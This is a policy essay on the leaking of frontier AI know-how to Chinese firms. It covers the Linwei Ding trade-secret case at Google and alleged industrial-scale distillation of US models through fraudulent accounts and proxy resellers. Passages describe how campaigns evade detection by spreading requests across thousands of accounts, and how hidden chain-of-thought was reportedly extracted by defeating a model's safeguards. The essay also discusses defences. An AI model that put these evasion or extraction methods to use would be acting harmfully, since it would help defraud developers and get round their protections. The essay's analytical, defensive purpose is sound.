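A Chinese laboratory that loses access to chips it rents in Malaysia can make up some of the loss by copying what better-equipped rivals have learned. Many of those rivals are frontier developers, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. An employee can copy a developer's confidential files, or an outsider can put millions of questions to its model and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. American law clearly makes the employee's copying a crime, but developers have relied mostly on their terms of service and their own defences to prevent distillation.

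### Nineteen months

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. He uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one cited more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages.

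The files described how Google builds and runs the machines that train its models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists details of Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card, but no model weights. A competitor with these files would still have needed chips, data and engineers, but could have skipped some of Google's trial and error.

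Ding was meanwhile looking for work in China. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a start-up called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. While he was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

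According to the original indictment, he avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. In early December 2023 Google noticed another upload, which he had made from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google found the earlier uploads, which went back 19 months, only at the end of December, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

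Background checks at hiring would not have prevented this, because he joined three years before the first upload. Routinely comparing badge records with travel and login locations might have exposed the badge trick. Searching Chinese company registers for employees' names might also have exposed him, though Google would have had to check everyone or explain why it had chosen certain employees.

### The espionage counts

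Federal agents arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

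US law protects business information as a trade secret if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts against Ding, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The timing of Ding's application to a Shanghai talent plan weakened the prosecution's case. He promised in it to help China's computing reach an international level, but the application dates from late 2023, months after the uploads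 that the charges covered.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. The usual range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing.

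The low range weakens prosecution as a deterrent to engineers. Sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, and Google still had its files after they were copied. An engineer who expects to run a well-funded company in China may accept the risk of a year in prison, especially if he plans to leave before his employer notices.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five entities in Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*; Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require the standard of proof that the espionage charges failed to meet. They make it harder for the companies to do business with Americans but cannot recover the files.

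### Learning from another model's answers

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a passage. Its developer compares each prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's weights to make the real word more likely. In distillation, a model called the student trains on answers from a stronger model, called the teacher. If the teacher has corrected a hundred thousand faulty programs, the student can learn from those answers to make similar corrections. The teacher's weights and code stay on its own developer's servers.

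A student model learns much more from the teacher's reasoning than from a bare answer, because a worked solution gives it every step to imitate. Many models write out such steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hide or summarise this text partly because rivals want to train on it.

Distillation is also a normal way to make cheaper products. Anthropic and other developers use it to train smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without permission, usually using fake accounts and stolen cards or passwords.

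The technique is cheap. If an average answer runs to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and a million tokens cost $25, 150 million answers would cost about $7.5 million. Long programming tasks would cost several times more, because customers also pay for the text a model reads, but that would still be less than the $100 million-plus that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4.

### What the developers reported

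OpenAI wrote to the House China committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected new methods of evading its defences. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that Chinese companies were hiding behind third-party routers (services that pass requests on to a model) and networks of unauthorised resellers.

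Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two senators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In September, Anthropic described operations by seven Chinese companies. All the figures in the table are Anthropic's own, and no outsider has published a check of them.

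| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
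| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during a ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect customers' exchanges with American models, and that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

The two Alibaba figures are hard to reconcile. The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If both counts are right, at least 122 million more followed between 6 June and the end of July, or over 2 million a day. Either Anthropic's complaint to the senators did little to deter Alibaba, which more than tripled its pace afterwards, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

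The number of exchanges also does not measure how much a company learned. Most of Zhipu's requests were for Claude to clean up material that Zhipu had already extracted. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as those of its model Kimi, so some of its exchanges served customers as well as training. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial", but Anthropic could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

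### Transfer stations

The campaigns resemble the procurement networks that bought centrifuge parts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so proxy services called "transfer stations" open accounts under false names and resell access, much as a front company in Dubai resells pumps. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary requests from other customers.

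Spreading requests across many accounts makes each account look harmless. In the campaign described in the June letter, an average account made about 26 requests a day, which a programmer could easily make in a morning. To detect such a campaign, an AI developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are requesting the same thing.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such a match is better evidence than a Chinese internet address, but shared proxies complicate attribution. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would be a mistake to attribute a whole pool of accounts to one company.

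Like the intelligence services that watched Khan, developers must choose between acting immediately and watching for longer. Blocking an account stops one customer but warns the rest of the network. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before taking broader action. Waiting can reveal more about an operation, but it also gives the other side more answers to train on. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of that version's release.

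### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

The US government has largely endorsed the accusations. In September 2026 the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), CISA (which defends civilian networks) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Five of the six companies are also on Anthropic's September list. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own logs, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

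The advisory's dates are also a problem. It says DeepSeek copied certain American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of those models is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train a later version of V3, but that would have been after the period the advisory gives.

Officials and Anthropic also describe Moonshot's campaign differently. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to build Kimi K3. The September advisory repeats the claim. Anthropic's report that month says that the requests Moonshot relayed for its customers went overwhelmingly to a different model, Opus, and that Zhipu targeted Fable but gave up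 because of the model's safeguards. The government may have other evidence about Moonshot, but it should explain the difference.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when Fox News and TechInformed published their reports. Alibaba had not replied to a June request for comment from Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, said distillation was a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to false identities, stolen cards and unauthorized use of its model.

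### Terms that nobody signed

A developer's terms of service can forbid customers from training competing models on its models' answers. Anyone who opens an account accepts those terms and can be liable for breaking them. But the named customer may not exist, the proxy service may have no assets in the United States, and a Chinese court may not enforce the claim. A laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the terms.

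Trade-secret law does not readily protect a model's ordinary answers, because the developer sells them to the public. It might cover hidden reasoning that someone extracts by defeating a technical barrier, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, though a court would have to decide whether tricking a model amounts to theft. Fraud law covers stolen credit cards and passwords more clearly, but investigators would still have to find the culprits and bring them within reach of an American court.

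Congress is considering a more direct response, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models and consider adding them to the Entity List or imposing financial sanctions. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed it in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.

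An Entity List entry would mainly restrict the supply of chips and other American technology. Anthropic argues that this matters because large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, but an entry would not stop anyone from opening a fake account. Defining the offence is harder. A law against learning from another model's answers could also apply to American companies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says the South China Morning Post reported that the Inkling model from Thinking Machines, an American developer, drew some early training data from models including Moonshot's. A law against fraud and deliberate evasion of access limits would be narrower and easier to defend.

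### The control on weights

In January 2025, BIS issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the largest unpublished models, but it never enforced the rule. Its November 2026 rule on remote access removed that requirement, as National Law Review explains.

The rescinded BIS control on model weights would have made little difference to either form of copying, because Ding took designs and software and distillers collect a model's answers, rather than weights. Stealing weights remains a crime under trade-secret law. The rescission matters more when a developer willingly sends weights abroad, for instance to a foreign data centre that runs its model for local customers. Under the control, BIS would have had to approve some of those transfers in advance and could have attached security conditions.

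Without a licensing rule, developers have to rely more on physical and technical protection. Model weights are easier to protect than documents because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the servers that hold it can send out only 10 megabits a second, copying it takes more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. Ding's 2,000 pages could have passed through the same connection within minutes. A developer therefore also needs to limit who can open sensitive documents, and to investigate when an engineer reads many that are unrelated to his job.

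### What governments offer developers

The best-documented government support for developers is written guidance. Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, developers should consider limiting how fast outside customers can query a model, because this makes reverse engineering harder. In May 2025, the NSA, the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies issued joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems, though it deals mostly with tampering.

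The September 2026 advisory is more specific. It tells developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for single subscriptions with a whole company's traffic. These are red flags, like a fruit packer's interest in corrosion-resistant seals. The agencies also named six companies, which told smaller developers and cloud providers whom to watch for.

Warnings about a particular employee or approach have to be given privately. Officials can do this in a defensive briefing, but they may decide not to, as Nvidia's experience showed. Much of the useful information about distillation also comes from developers, who can see the requests. Neither Anthropic, which knows what its customers asked, nor the NSA, which may know who owns a proxy service in Singapore, can reliably identify the laboratory behind the requests on its own.

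By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing signs of distillation with one another. If a laboratory sent 8,000 similar prompts to each of three developers, and each developer investigated only at 10,000, none would notice until they combined their counts and found 24,000. Anthropic says that antitrust law makes sharing harder, because competitors who exchange information may be accused of collusion. Congress could protect the sharing of account details and attack methods while keeping the usual rules for discussions of prices and customers.

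A government-run exchange is further off. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan promised an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, and said that defence and intelligence agencies would help developers guard against insiders and hackers. In April 2026 House Republicans were still calling for a government-backed centre to detect distillation. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. If it passes, NIST would have 180 days to begin consulting industry but no deadline for writing the standards.

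Staff vetting is the weakest part. American security clearances are for people who handle classified material, which commercial chip engineers usually do not. Britain's ATAS scheme does not cover British staff. Companies can check references and criminal records themselves, but they are poorly placed to discover that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone. A government that offered to check names for them would need rules on what it could disclose and how applicants could challenge mistakes.

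### Seven months

Protecting know-how is worth less if rivals will soon discover it anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017. Chinese laboratories publish their own methods, hire experienced engineers and run experiments, so they would still make progress, though more slowly, if every leak were stopped.

Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. Epoch AI published a matching estimate in January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests of ability. Most of the leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download their weights, so the figure is also a rough guide to the lag of open models, although some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

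The lag between Chinese and American laboratories does not measure how much the Chinese ones gained from theft or copying. With a seven-month lag, copying could have saved them three months, if they would otherwise have been ten months behind, or only two weeks, if they would otherwise have been seven and a half months behind. The lag can also shrink because an American developer delays a release, or grow because Chinese companies cannot get chips.

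A controlled experiment would give better evidence of how much copying helps. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on a few million answers from a frontier model and another on the best public data, then give both the same tests. Anthropic reports that its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but that report gives no figures for the gain, so outsiders cannot convert it into months of development time.

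Even a few months of delay may be valuable. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, argues that each month gives the United States time to build safeguards. Anthropic says a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its protections. This is a stronger reason to protect abilities that could help someone attack computer networks or make biological weapons than to protect routine ones, such as writing customer-service emails.

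### Suspicion of Chinese staff

The Ding case may encourage developers to distrust every engineer born in China. After the China Initiative, many scientists of Chinese origin considered leaving the United States, and AI companies depend heavily on these scientists. The case is poor support for such distrust because a judge found that prosecutors had not proved Ding meant to help the Chinese government, and he could have stolen the same files to start a company in California.

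Checks that apply to everyone would have been more useful than screening by nationality. Google could require all engineers with access to chip designs to declare outside jobs, and investigate anyone who moves confidential text into personal accounts. Nationality is even less useful for detecting distillation, because the proxy services invent their customers' identities.

### Researchers who look like distillers

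Independent researchers test models by sending thousands of similar questions, often on one narrow subject. Anthropic describes high volume, repetition and a narrow focus as hallmarks of a distillation attack. A university group measuring whether a model gives dangerous chemical advice could therefore look much like an AI lab collecting training data.

The defences can therefore damage research that governments also want. Hiding a model's chain of thought makes it harder to study how the model reaches its answers. Fraudsters exploited educational accounts and security research programmes, so Anthropic has tightened checks on them, which means more paperwork for honest users. The most worrying defence is the American agencies' advice to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, because a researcher wrongly flagged as one could unknowingly publish false results.

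Blocking an account openly is better, because its owner can complain. Developers could also register research groups in advance and give them higher limits, with an outside body to hear appeals. Some distillers would try to pose as academics, but checking a few hundred research groups is much easier than checking millions of customers.

### Accusers with something to gain

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It has asked Congress to penalise them and to close gaps in the chip controls, and it argues that their progress depends significantly on American models. That argument suits Anthropic, whose customers might otherwise ask why a Chinese model costs so much less.

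Critics also call the complaint hypocritical. Music publishers allege in a lawsuit that Anthropic trained Claude on song lyrics without permission, which Anthropic contests. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, accused Anthropic of stealing training data "at a massive scale", according to Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’*. If Anthropic broke the law, its victims deserve compensation, but Alibaba would still have no right to use stolen credit cards.

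The conflict of interest matters most for claims that only the accuser can check. Developers could let an independent auditor examine a sample of the accounts, with customers' personal details removed, and publish how many it could confidently link to each laboratory. The auditor should also look for accounts the developer had wrongly blamed. Governments could reasonably ask for this audit before using a company's figures to justify sanctions on its competitors.
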